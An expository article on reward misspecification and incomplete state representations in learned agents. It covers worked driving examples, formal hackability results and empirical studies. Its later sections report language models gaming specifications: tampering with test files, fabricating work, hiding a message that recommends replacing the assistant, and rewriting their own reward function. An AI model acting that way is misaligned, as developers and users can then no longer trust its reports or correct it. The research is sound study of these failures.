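# Misspecified rewards and incomplete state representations as sources of failure in learned agents

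## States, rewards and two ways a design can fall short

A learned agent is a program that acquires its behaviour from experience, often in a simulator, instead of following rules written by a programmer. In reinforcement learning, a common method for building such agents, the designers supply a reward and a description of the situation before learning starts. The reward is a number that scores what happens, and the agent bases its choices on the description. A training algorithm then searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible.

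This search can go exactly as planned and still produce an agent that does harm. If the reward leaves out something the designers cared about, nothing in training pushes the agent to respect it. This defect is called reward misspecification. If the description lacks a fact that the right action depends on, the agent cannot act on that fact, however long it trains. This is called an incomplete state representation. Both defects produce systematic errors, meaning that the agent repeats the same mistake in the same kind of situation. They can occur together, and they can look identical to an outside observer.

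### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually study both defects in one mathematical model, the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto give the standard version in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step t, the agent receives a state Sₜ and chooses an action Aₜ. One step later, it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state Sₜ₊₁. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r when the agent takes action a in state s.

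When a car approaches a puddle, its state might include its speed, the distance to the puddle and whether a pedestrian is standing at the roadside. Each of these variables is a state feature. The actions are to slow down or to keep going. The transition probabilities describe how likely each outcome of an action is. For example, braking normally lowers the speed, but less reliably on ice.

The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

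Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation it can distinguish. To compare actions, the agent needs to know their values. The value of action a in state s is the return the agent can expect from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards. The agent can estimate these values without knowing p by keeping a running average of the returns that followed each action in each state. Sutton and Barto note that these averages converge to the true values as the number of visits grows. The agent can then improve its policy by preferring the actions with higher averages.

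A process is "Markov" if the present state and action suffice to predict the next state and reward, so that knowing the earlier history would not improve the prediction. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose state is its current camera image. The robot can capture identical images while moving at different velocities, and the same motor command then leads to different places. The image therefore fails the condition, but adding recent images or an estimate of velocity may fix this. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the condition as a restriction on the state, not on the world. This view is useful to engineers because the state is the part they can change.

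### The world, its description and what the designers want

The formalism uses one set of states and one reward function, which makes it easy to forget that they stand for something else. Three things need to be kept separate: the world in which the agent acts, the description of that world on which it bases its choices, and what its designers want from it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) makes part of this distinction in its notation, using E for the environment and M̃ for the model with which the agent reasons. M̃ has its own states, actions, transitions and reward. Any of these may fail to match E, and the reward may also fail to match what the people who deploy the agent want.

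The true reward is the reward function that would rank the agent's behaviour the way its designers want. They may not have written this function down, and often nobody could. The proxy reward is the function that the agent receives or learns in place of the true one. Bista calls the reward "part of the model, not a fact of nature".

Reward misspecification is a difference between the proxy and true rewards that changes how some behaviours are ranked. Differences that don't affect the ranking are harmless. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ), which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In a task that can end, the same change can alter which policy is best. For example, designers often give a maze-running robot a reward of −1 for each step so that it hurries to the exit. If they add 2 to each of these rewards, the robot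 earns 1 for every step it stays inside, so its best policy is never to leave.

A badly chosen proxy for the true reward does the same kind of damage as an omission. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, since it might find a way to take them even when doing so loses the game. Reward hacking is behaviour that increases the proxy reward but does worse by the true reward.

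An incomplete state representation is a description of the situation that lacks a feature on which the right action depends. Every description leaves out nearly everything, but a driving agent loses nothing by not knowing the colour of the houses. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a harmful case, in which a car learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car can't tell whether an ambulance is behind it (a problem called aliasing), though it should pull over if there is one and drive on if there isn't. Formally, many real states map to a single state of the agent, and a policy assigns one rule to that state. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that no amount of training in the simulator can teach such an agent the right action in both situations.

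### A car meets a puddle

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes an autonomous car that has been carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules, but drives through puddles at speed and splashes people nearby. Driving this way is the best policy for a car that optimises travel time.

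An invented example shows how the two defects behave separately and together. Suppose the designers' true reward is −1 for slowing for a puddle, because of the lost time, −10 for splashing a pedestrian, and 0 for driving fast past an empty pavement. A pedestrian is present in 20% of passes. Each pass is a separate decision, so discounting is irrelevant.

With a complete reward and a complete state, the car slows when it detects a pedestrian and not otherwise. It receives a penalty of 1 on a fifth of its passes, so its average penalty is 0.2 per pass.

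Now suppose the reward omits splashing, but the car still detects pedestrians. The proxy reward penalizes slowing by 1 and doesn't penalize driving fast, whether or not anyone is on the pavement. The car therefore always drives fast, because it has the information it needs but no incentive to use it. The true penalty is 10 in a fifth of the passes, or 2 per pass on average.

If the reward is correct but the state leaves out pedestrians, the car must treat all puddles alike. Driving fast carries an average penalty of 2 and slowing down carries a penalty of 1, so the car always slows down. Its average penalty is five times that of the complete design, entirely because it also slows down when the pavement is empty, but half that of the car with the defective reward.

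With both defects the car again always drives fast, for a cost of 2.

| Reward | Pedestrians in the state? | Present in 20% of passes | Present in 5% of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts splashing | Yes | Slows for pedestrians only: 0.2 | Slows for pedestrians only: 0.05 |
| Omits splashing | Yes | Always fast: 2 | Always fast: 0.5 |
| Counts splashing | No | Always slow: 1 | Always fast: 0.5 |
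| Omits splashing | No | Always fast: 2 | Always fast: 0.5 |

An engineer who starts from the bottom row, at 20%, and suspects the sensors might add a pedestrian detector and retrain the car. The cost would stay at 2, because the reward would still give the car no reason to respond to what it detects. Correcting only the reward would lower the cost to 1, and making both repairs would lower it to 0.2.

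In the last column, pedestrians are present in only 5% of passes, so driving fast incurs an average penalty of 0.5, less than the penalty of 1 for slowing. A car with a correct reward but no pedestrians in its state therefore always drives fast. So does a car that detects every pedestrian but has a reward that omits splashing. Because both cars behave the same way and incur the same penalty, watching a car at these puddles will not reveal which defect it has. If a car has both defects, adding the detector alone leaves the average penalty at 0.5, and so does correcting the reward alone. An engineer who tested each repair separately could reasonably, but wrongly, dismiss both.

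The car with the correct reward switches from slow to fast where the two averages meet, at 10p = 1, or when pedestrians are present in 10% of passes. The missing feature also does the most harm at this point. The car's average penalty is 1 per pass whichever action it takes, compared with 0.1 for a car that detects pedestrians. The gap narrows on either side of this point because one action avoids a larger share of the avoidable penalty.

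All of this assumes that the agent learns the average penalty for each action. To do so, the car must receive a penalty of 10 after every splash in training, even when the pedestrian is missing from its state. This assumption is natural in the standard model, where the reward comes from outside the agent. A car designed to guard against the worst outcome would instead compare the penalty of 10 for a splash with the penalty of 1 for slowing, and would slow at every puddle, whether the chance of splashing someone was 5% or 20%.

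Bista is right to infer that a state representation is incomplete when the Markov condition fails, but the example also shows that an incomplete representation can satisfy the condition. If pedestrians turn up independently from one pass to the next, the car's history doesn't help predict whether any will be on the next pavement. A state without pedestrians then predicts the next reward as well as the full history does, because 20% of fast passes cause a splash whatever came before. The condition therefore holds, even though the state lacks the one feature on which the right action depends.

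Designers can easily make such an omission in good faith. In one of their driving experiments, Saisubramanian and colleagues removed puddles and nearby pedestrians from the state because neither mattered for the car's assigned task. This left speed as the only feature from which the car could learn about side effects, which are undesired effects that the agent's model does not represent or penalise. People could then give conflicting feedback on the same action at the same speed, and the car did worse at avoiding side effects.

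### Failures with other causes

Bad actions can also have other causes. If a car hasn't trained long enough to find the best policy for the reward and state it was given, the problem is poor optimisation, which more training or a better algorithm can fix. If sensor noise makes a detector miss an occasional pedestrian, the errors are random and occur across different situations rather than recurring in the same one.

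Goal misgeneralisation is harder to tell apart from the other two failures. The reward is sound and the observations are adequate, but the agent learns a different goal that happened to fit its training. If the puddle car trained in a town where pedestrians stood only at bus shelters, it might learn to slow down for shelters. It would splash no one in training, but elsewhere it would splash people, even though it could detect them and its reward penalises splashing them.

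In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the effect in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent's only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. The reward function was still correct in the new levels, because it still rewarded reaching the coin. But in the training levels, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favour either goal.

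*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that more directly rules out a missing observation as the cause. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and in training it could follow an expert bot that took the correct route. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong route, the agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, although its observations included its past rewards. The agent showed simple incompetence in a different test, where the researchers flipped its view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Shah and colleagues reserve the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where the agent has the abilities that the intended goal requires but its behaviour fits some other goal. They do not require the agent to have an inner representation of that other goal.

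The difference matters in practice because the remedies differ. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a grid game where agents gather apples and pick up shields to protect against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced periods without monsters during training and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

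More varied experience would not have helped the car in the ambulance example, because its state cannot represent an ambulance. It also would not help a car whose reward omits splashing, since each further puddle would confirm that driving fast brings more reward. Greater competence can even make matters worse when the goal is wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if an agent plans with a learned model of the world and biased reward estimates, a more accurate model helps it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

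## Misspecified rewards: their forms and the evidence

Even careful designers can leave something out of a reward. Economists and legal scholars have studied the same problem in contracts, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on their work to argue that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

An ideal contract would state what the hired party receives for every action in every state of the world. A reward function similarly assigns a number to each action in each state. Real contracts fall well short of the ideal. Even a seemingly complete order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for $200, doesn't cover a hurricane that wipes out the crop or a delivery of rotten peas.

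### Why designers leave things out

Sometimes a reward is misspecified because nobody anticipated a particular behavior. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 26 surprising results from machine learning, describes a controller for a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnets. The controller learned to keep the plasma stable by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. Human engineers knew to avoid those coils, but the reward contained no penalty for using them. The physicists asked the team not to run the strategy again, and the team then removed the coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it.

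In other cases designers foresee the problem and decide that covering it isn't worth the engineering effort, much as lawyers leave out a clause that would cost more to draft and enforce than it is likely to save.

Some goals also can't be written into a reward because the training system has no way to compute them, just as a contract can't usefully depend on something no court can verify. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system that should improve its users' wellbeing. Wellbeing is hard to measure, so engineers use clicks or viewing time instead.

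Leaving a gap can even be sensible. Parties who expect to learn more may sign an incomplete contract and renegotiate it later. Designers may likewise release a system and plan to revise its reward once they see how it behaves. Whether this is wise depends on how much harm the system can do before the revision.

The analogy is imperfect. A farmer knows that rotten peas don't count, and if he pretends otherwise, a court can read the missing term into the contract, whereas an agent trained from scratch has only its numerical reward. On the other hand, the farmer has interests of his own that the contract must overcome, while an artificial agent gets its goal from its designers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that this advantage disappears once the written reward differs from the intended one, because the agent may then earn the most reward through actions that leave the designers worse off.

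### Three forms of misspecification

Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards into three forms, which they illustrate with road traffic.

**Misweighting** means that the proxy reward contains the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, a city may want short commutes and little hard acceleration, because hard acceleration raises carbon emissions. A proxy that gives acceleration too little weight is misweighted. Whether this does harm depends on the policies available. In an invented example, a calm driving policy takes 30 minutes and uses 10 units of acceleration, while an aggressive one takes 27 minutes and uses 16. If the true penalty is one point per minute and one per unit of acceleration, the calm policy has the lower total, 40 against 43. It still has the lower total if the proxy weights acceleration at 0.7 (37 against 38.2), but at 0.2 the aggressive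 policy does (30.2 against 32). The ranking flips at a weight of 0.5, so a designer could set the weight well below its true value of 1 and still get the calm policy, as long as it stayed above 0.5.

**Ontological misspecification** means that the proxy reward uses a different quantity than the true reward does to represent the same concept. For example, congestion could be measured by average commute time or by average speed. An agent that maximises average speed can behave very differently from one that minimises commute time, even though the two measures seem interchangeable.

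**Scope misspecification** means the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a period. A city might monitor only its highways because monitoring every road is too expensive. An agent could then improve the measured traffic by pushing congestion onto local streets.

Rewards that omit a consideration entirely are hard to classify under this scheme. Pan and colleagues class a reward that ignores political cost as ontological, but it could equally be misweighting with a weight of zero. The same goes for the puddle car whose reward omits splashing. The labels are still useful for repairs, because they distinguish weights that need adjusting, quantities that need replacing, and measurements that need extending.

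### Faulty rewards, faulty simulators and tampering

In the best-known case of reward hacking, OpenAI researchers in 2016 trained an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. They assumed that a high score would reflect progress towards finishing the race. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players. The failure arose because the score was a poor proxy for winning the race, not because the game malfunctioned.

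A simulator bug is a different fault from a misspecified reward. OpenAI researchers trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The seekers learned to stand on boxes and "surf" to the hiders' shelters, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The fault was in the simulator's transitions, not in the reward for finding hiders, which was reasonable.

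Tampering changes the process that produces the reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses this criterion to distinguish tampering from proxy gaming in language models that work with files and code. Editing the program that checks the work is tampering, but producing a nearly empty file that passes a shallow check is proxy gaming, because the checking program still runs as written.

Whether a failure counts as a flaw in the reward or in the environment depends partly on which repair the researchers choose. Dharna and colleagues describe two exploits by agents learning to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The first came from a faulty reward, which counted damage to enemy shields. Shields regenerate, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the enemy. In the second, the agents ran outside the area in which the learning system controlled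 them. The game's scripted player then took over and fought competently, so the agents' reward rose. Because the researchers repaired the boundary, the catalogue lists the case as a flaw in the environment. Dharna and colleagues point out that it would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had penalised the handover instead.

The boundary between tampering and reward hacking is equally unclear. For an agent with access to files, the checking program is part of the environment, and editing it is an available action. If the reward is 1 whenever the tests pass, an agent that rewrites the tests satisfies the reward as written. Tampering of this kind is therefore a form of reward hacking, as are many exploits of simulator bugs.

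The distinction still matters for prevention, because a better reward doesn't help if the agent can overwrite it. Thaman compared an ordinary test environment with one that protected the evaluation files, restricted access to other files and verified each step. The share of runs containing an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the task completion rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

There is less evidence that models tamper with the reward itself unprompted. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. The models then rewrote their own reward function in fewer than 1% of test runs, although they had never been trained to do so. Further training against gaming did not eliminate this behavior. According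 to the review, such a curriculum is artificial and may not resemble ordinary training.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits by target. A model may inflate surface features such as length or politeness, fabricate the reasoning behind an answer, exploit the weaknesses of a particular judge, or interfere with tests and logs. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. Such a model need not tamper with anything, and it may behave exactly as intended as long as the grader's judgement is good.

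### The experiments of 2022

We know from anecdotes that reward hacking happens, but not when to expect it. Pan and colleagues ran one of the first systematic studies. They built nine misspecified proxy rewards in four simulated environments, trained agents on each proxy and then scored them by a true reward that the agents never received. They mainly varied the size of the neural network that chose the actions. The largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters (the values set by training) as the smallest, depending on the environment.

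In the traffic environment, the agent controlled the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID environment, it raised, lowered or maintained the level of social distancing rules in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The third environment was the Atari game Riverraid, in which the agent flew a plane over a river and shot enemies. In the fourth, the agent gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

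| True aim | Proxy reward | Form | Did true reward fall in larger models? | Sudden change in behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic: same | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic: same | Uses speed in place of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
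| Traffic: same | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID: low health, economic and political costs | Penalises health cost too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID: same | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid: points with smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid: points | Rewards survival and penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
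| Insulin: low expected cost of treatment | Uses health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of these, it fell suddenly at a certain model size, and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively at the same point. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. It worried them because a developer extrapolating from smaller models would have had little warning, and they proposed a benchmark, Polynomaly, for detecting such policies. True reward fell for only one of the four misweighted proxies, compared with three of the four ontological ones and the single case of restricted scope. Nine proxies are too few to establish that misweighting is generally safer.

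#### The car that would not merge

In one traffic task, cars on a slip road had to join a highway. The proxy reward was average speed, and the true reward depended on average commuting time. Smaller networks let their car merge, which slowed traffic on the highway slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This raised average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it left the people in the stopped car stuck.

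An example with invented numbers shows how refusing to merge can earn a higher reward when the reward is average speed. Suppose ten highway cars travel at 30 metres per second when nothing merges, and an eleventh car waits on the slip road. If it merges, all eleven travel at 27. If it stays put, ten cars travel at 30 and one at 0, which gives a slightly higher average of 27.3. If the measure is instead average time over a 3,000-metre trip, with a car that never arrives counted as taking 600 seconds, the average is 111 seconds when the car merges and 145 when it doesn't.

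The two measures diverge because travel time is distance divided by speed. A stopped car lowers the average speed by no more than its own share, but its travel time grows for as long as it stands still. At these speeds, stopping raises the average speed only if more than nine cars are on the highway, so the same reward function could pass a test on a quiet road and fail on a busy one.

#### The COVID and insulin policies

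In the COVID task, the proxy reward counted health and economic costs but not political ones. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their policies therefore scored well on the proxy but poorly on the true reward, which also counted the political cost of imposing strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection.

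Many readers will find this policy rather good, and they may react similarly to the one learned in the insulin task. The proxy in that task was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was expected cost from the viewpoint of a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assumed prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger network's treatment was more expensive overall, so it must have used more than 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevented.

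The experiments show that an agent will give up a great deal of whatever its reward leaves out, and that a larger network may give up more. They don't show that the agents' policies were bad in any absolute sense, because the researchers stipulated which reward was true in both tasks, and someone else could reasonably have chosen the other reward in the insulin task.

#### Training time, precision and better information

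Parameter count is only a rough measure of ability, so Pan and colleagues also varied other things, such as training time. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement. Proxy and true reward rose together for a while, and then the true reward fell. The table's "No" for this proxy therefore applies only to increases in network size. Developers who vary only one resource can miss harm that a proxy causes when another resource varies.

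One experiment in the traffic task varied how precisely the agent could control its cars by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Smaller steps, which gave finer control, left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward.

Increasing the rate of random testing in the population gave the COVID agent better information, but the agent earned about the same proxy reward and slightly less true reward. As with the puddle car, better information did not make up for a faulty reward.

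#### Positive correlation is not enough

Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy they examined, to check whether these proxies were so bad that failure was inevitable. The correlation was strongly positive in most cases, both early in training and when proxy reward was highest. Of the pairs they tested, only the one that replaced commuting time with speed at the merge had a negative correlation.

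A correlation between a proxy reward and the intended goal describes the situations that a particular policy visits, and those situations change as training changes the policy. Among boats that try to win, score and progress probably correlate well enough. They diverge in the lagoon, where an ordinary racer has no reason to linger but a search for higher scores eventually leads. Theorists have since asked when a proxy is safe under every such search, which is a much stricter requirement than correlation.

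Pairs with very high correlations showed no hacking, and the negatively correlated pair showed the most. Designers can therefore treat a low correlation as a warning, but a positive correlation doesn't rule out hacking.

#### The pacifist plane

The clearest null result came from Riverraid, a game whose score comes largely from destroying enemies. Pan and colleagues used that score as the true reward, but trained agents on a "pacifist" proxy that rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks did better on both rewards, even though the two seem to conflict. They steered more skilfully, shot less and survived much longer, and they collected points for passing checkpoints along the way. The misspecification, an ontological error, did no harm because the skill that raised the proxy also raised the true reward.

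Some agents in the same task found a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, so they earned a high pacifist reward without flying anywhere. Some agents therefore misbehaved even though there was no trend across network sizes.

### Rates in current language models

The networks of 2022 were small and learned a single task from scratch. Most research on reward hacking now concerns large language models, which generate text and can operate software. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, often with a reward that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. These models were also trained on a vast amount of text about what people want, so one might hope they would fill the gaps in a reward as a human contractor does.

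Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models for specification gaming in eight settings. They use the term for an action that developers or users don't intend but that scores highly under the task's evaluation. The models had already finished training and the tests didn't change them, so the tests measure a tendency that a model brings to a new task with a flawed scoring rule.

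In the data-entry setting, the model had to summarise three articles, but one of the files was empty. The scoring program checked only that each summary existed and had an acceptable length. The model gamed the task if it invented a summary for the empty file without reporting the problem. In the sales setting, the model was $45,000 short of its quota on the last day of the quarter. It had one valid sale, worth about $30,000, and several invalid ones, including one that belonged to a colleague, so reaching the quota counted as gaming the task. Two programming settings, one easy and one hard, each included a test with a wrong expected output, so only code that reproduced the error could pass every test.

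Two settings relied on comparisons. A customer service model had to send each customer a link for rating its performance. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for a rude, dissatisfied customer than for a friendly one, so that mere forgetfulness would not count as gaming. An email assistant had to decide whether its user should see a message recommending a replacement email assistant. The researchers compared its choices about this message with its choices about a message on replacing an assistant in another program. The last two settings were multiple-choice questions in which the prompt stated that a wrong or harmful answer would earn a high score.

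Every leading model in the study gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking will matter less over time than the effect of training.

To measure that effect, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had used reinforcement learning to train the first model to reason, which produced the second. The second model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was smallest in a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. Averaged over the pairs, the gaming rate rose by 43% in non-coding settings and by 301% in coding settings. The researchers suggest that this difference may reflect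 the large share of coding tasks in the models' training.

Some of the rise may reflect the newer models' greater ability. In complicated settings such as data entry, the earlier models sometimes made too little progress to have a chance to game the task. The researchers also lacked access to the leading models' training, so they could not tell whether those models had learned specific exploits during training or had acquired a style of reasoning that leads to exploits.

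Telling models not to use the specific exploit reduced gaming almost to zero in the sales setting, but much less in the programming ones. Ordinary users would benefit less from such instructions, since they rarely know the exploit in advance.

Thaman's benchmark differs slightly in that every task has an honest solution. The 13 models had to process data, search logs, speed up programs and reconstruct files over several steps. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but received little of its reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The gap between these two models appeared in all four kinds of task. Thaman notes that they differ in all of their later training, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

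These percentages depend heavily on how researchers build their tests, so they don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use. The behaviour has not gone away. In *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026), Gui reported that nearly every recent coding model he tested tried to obtain an existing answer when it was supposed to work one out. The attempts clustered on the hardest problems.

### Do more capable agents hack more?

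Newer studies that vary model size or training time within one set-up support the 2022 finding. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a language model with 1.5 billion parameters finished training with a hack rate of 8%, while three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 45% to 50%. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked the true reward while language models trained on a proxy. When cheating began, the true reward stopped rising in two of the models and fell in two others, much as it had for the Riverraid agent that trained for longer.

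On Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of tasks with an exploit rate of 0%, while OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% with an exploit rate of 11.8%. Released models of about equal ability can evidently differ greatly in how often they hack. Extra reasoning had only a modest effect in the study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. All six models gamed more overall at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed less at high effort in at least one setting.

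Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite trend. They asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The researchers measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. All the models did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the stronger ones had smaller gaps. Every model still had a gap, and the gaps tended to be larger for larger programs.

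This measure counts some honest failures as hacking, because a weak programmer can write each feature in good faith and still be unable to make them work together. One agent clearly did exploit the tests by producing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But the overall trend may mainly reflect stronger models writing better software, so it is weak evidence that they are less inclined to hack.

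A case in the catalogue by Dharna and colleagues suggests that better exploration can make an agent more likely to exploit a flawed reward. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Researchers gave it additional rewards based on a language model's assessment of progress, and it recorded an unprecedented 40% success rate without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which make monsters appear to change shape at random. The reward function registered success whenever a neighbouring monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had never found this exploit, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more effectively.

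In Minecraft, by contrast, skill at crafting tools kept an agent from exploiting a flawed reward. A glitch made an item appear in the player's inventory without being crafted, and the reward counted the item as real. An agent that began with general training on videos of human players exploited the glitch and never learned to make a wooden pickaxe. Another agent began with training focused on the opening minutes of the game, when people make simple tools. It avoided the problem because it could already craft real tools, which led to larger rewards later on.

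Greater ability makes both exploits easier to find and honest work easier to complete, and which effect is larger depends on the task. Thaman tested this by making tasks harder, with more data and tighter limits, while leaving the available exploits unchanged. The median number of tool calls in successful honest solutions rose from 12 to 23. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, though the latter change was too small to be significant on its own. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found more hacking on harder tasks for most of the five models it covered.

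Harder tasks reduce reward hacking when they also make the exploit harder. The models in *Countdown-Code* cheated less on harder programming problems than on easier ones, apparently because it was also harder to cheat successfully. A developer who finds almost no hacking on easy tasks therefore knows little about hacking on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, especially if the shortcut stays easy while the honest work gets harder.

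## When optimising an incomplete reward makes outcomes worse

Experiments can show that one proxy failed with one agent, but developers want to know before training whether a proxy is safe to optimise. Theorists have tried to answer that question with proofs. Some show only that a proxy ranks two policies in the wrong order, while others show that an agent leaves its designers worse off than if they had never switched it on, but these need much stronger assumptions.

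### Rewards that disagree about two policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected return under the other. The two functions are hackable if the agent has policies π and π′ for which

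J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy and true reward functions are unhackable if they never rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. Switching to a policy in the set with a higher proxy reward can then never lower the true reward. Ties don't count as disagreement, so a proxy may rate two policies equally even though the designers prefer one.

A household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a fixed reward for each room. The designers value the rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. If they leave out the kitchen, the proxy reward is [1, 1, 0]. When one set of rooms scores higher than another under this proxy, it must contain at least one more of the attic and the bedroom. Including the kitchen adds only one point to the other set's true reward, so the other set can at most tie, and the proxy is safe. With the proxy [1, 0, 0], the robot would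 rather clean the attic alone than the bedroom and the kitchen together, although the true reward is 1 for the attic and 2 for the other two rooms, so this proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair. In this house, designers can safely omit rooms as long as the omitted rooms are worth no more in total than any single room they keep.

A proxy that ignores differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the true values. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that values each room at 1 never reverses a preference between sets of rooms. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy favours the attic and bedroom together over the kitchen alone, even though the two are worth only 2.5.

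Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a simplification if it turns some of the true reward's strict rankings into ties and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. For example, the proxy [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2]. The safe proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of [1, 1, 1], because it ranks the attic above the kitchen when the designers are indifferent between them.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

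The proxy [1, 1, 0] was safe only because the robot either cleaned a room or didn't. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. One policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, so it earns 0.5 under both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 under the proxy and 1.4 under the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

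This happens in every finite Markov decision process, and visit counts explain why. The visit count of an action in a state is the expected number of times that a policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the visit count times the reward:

J(π) = Σ F(s, a) R(s, a)

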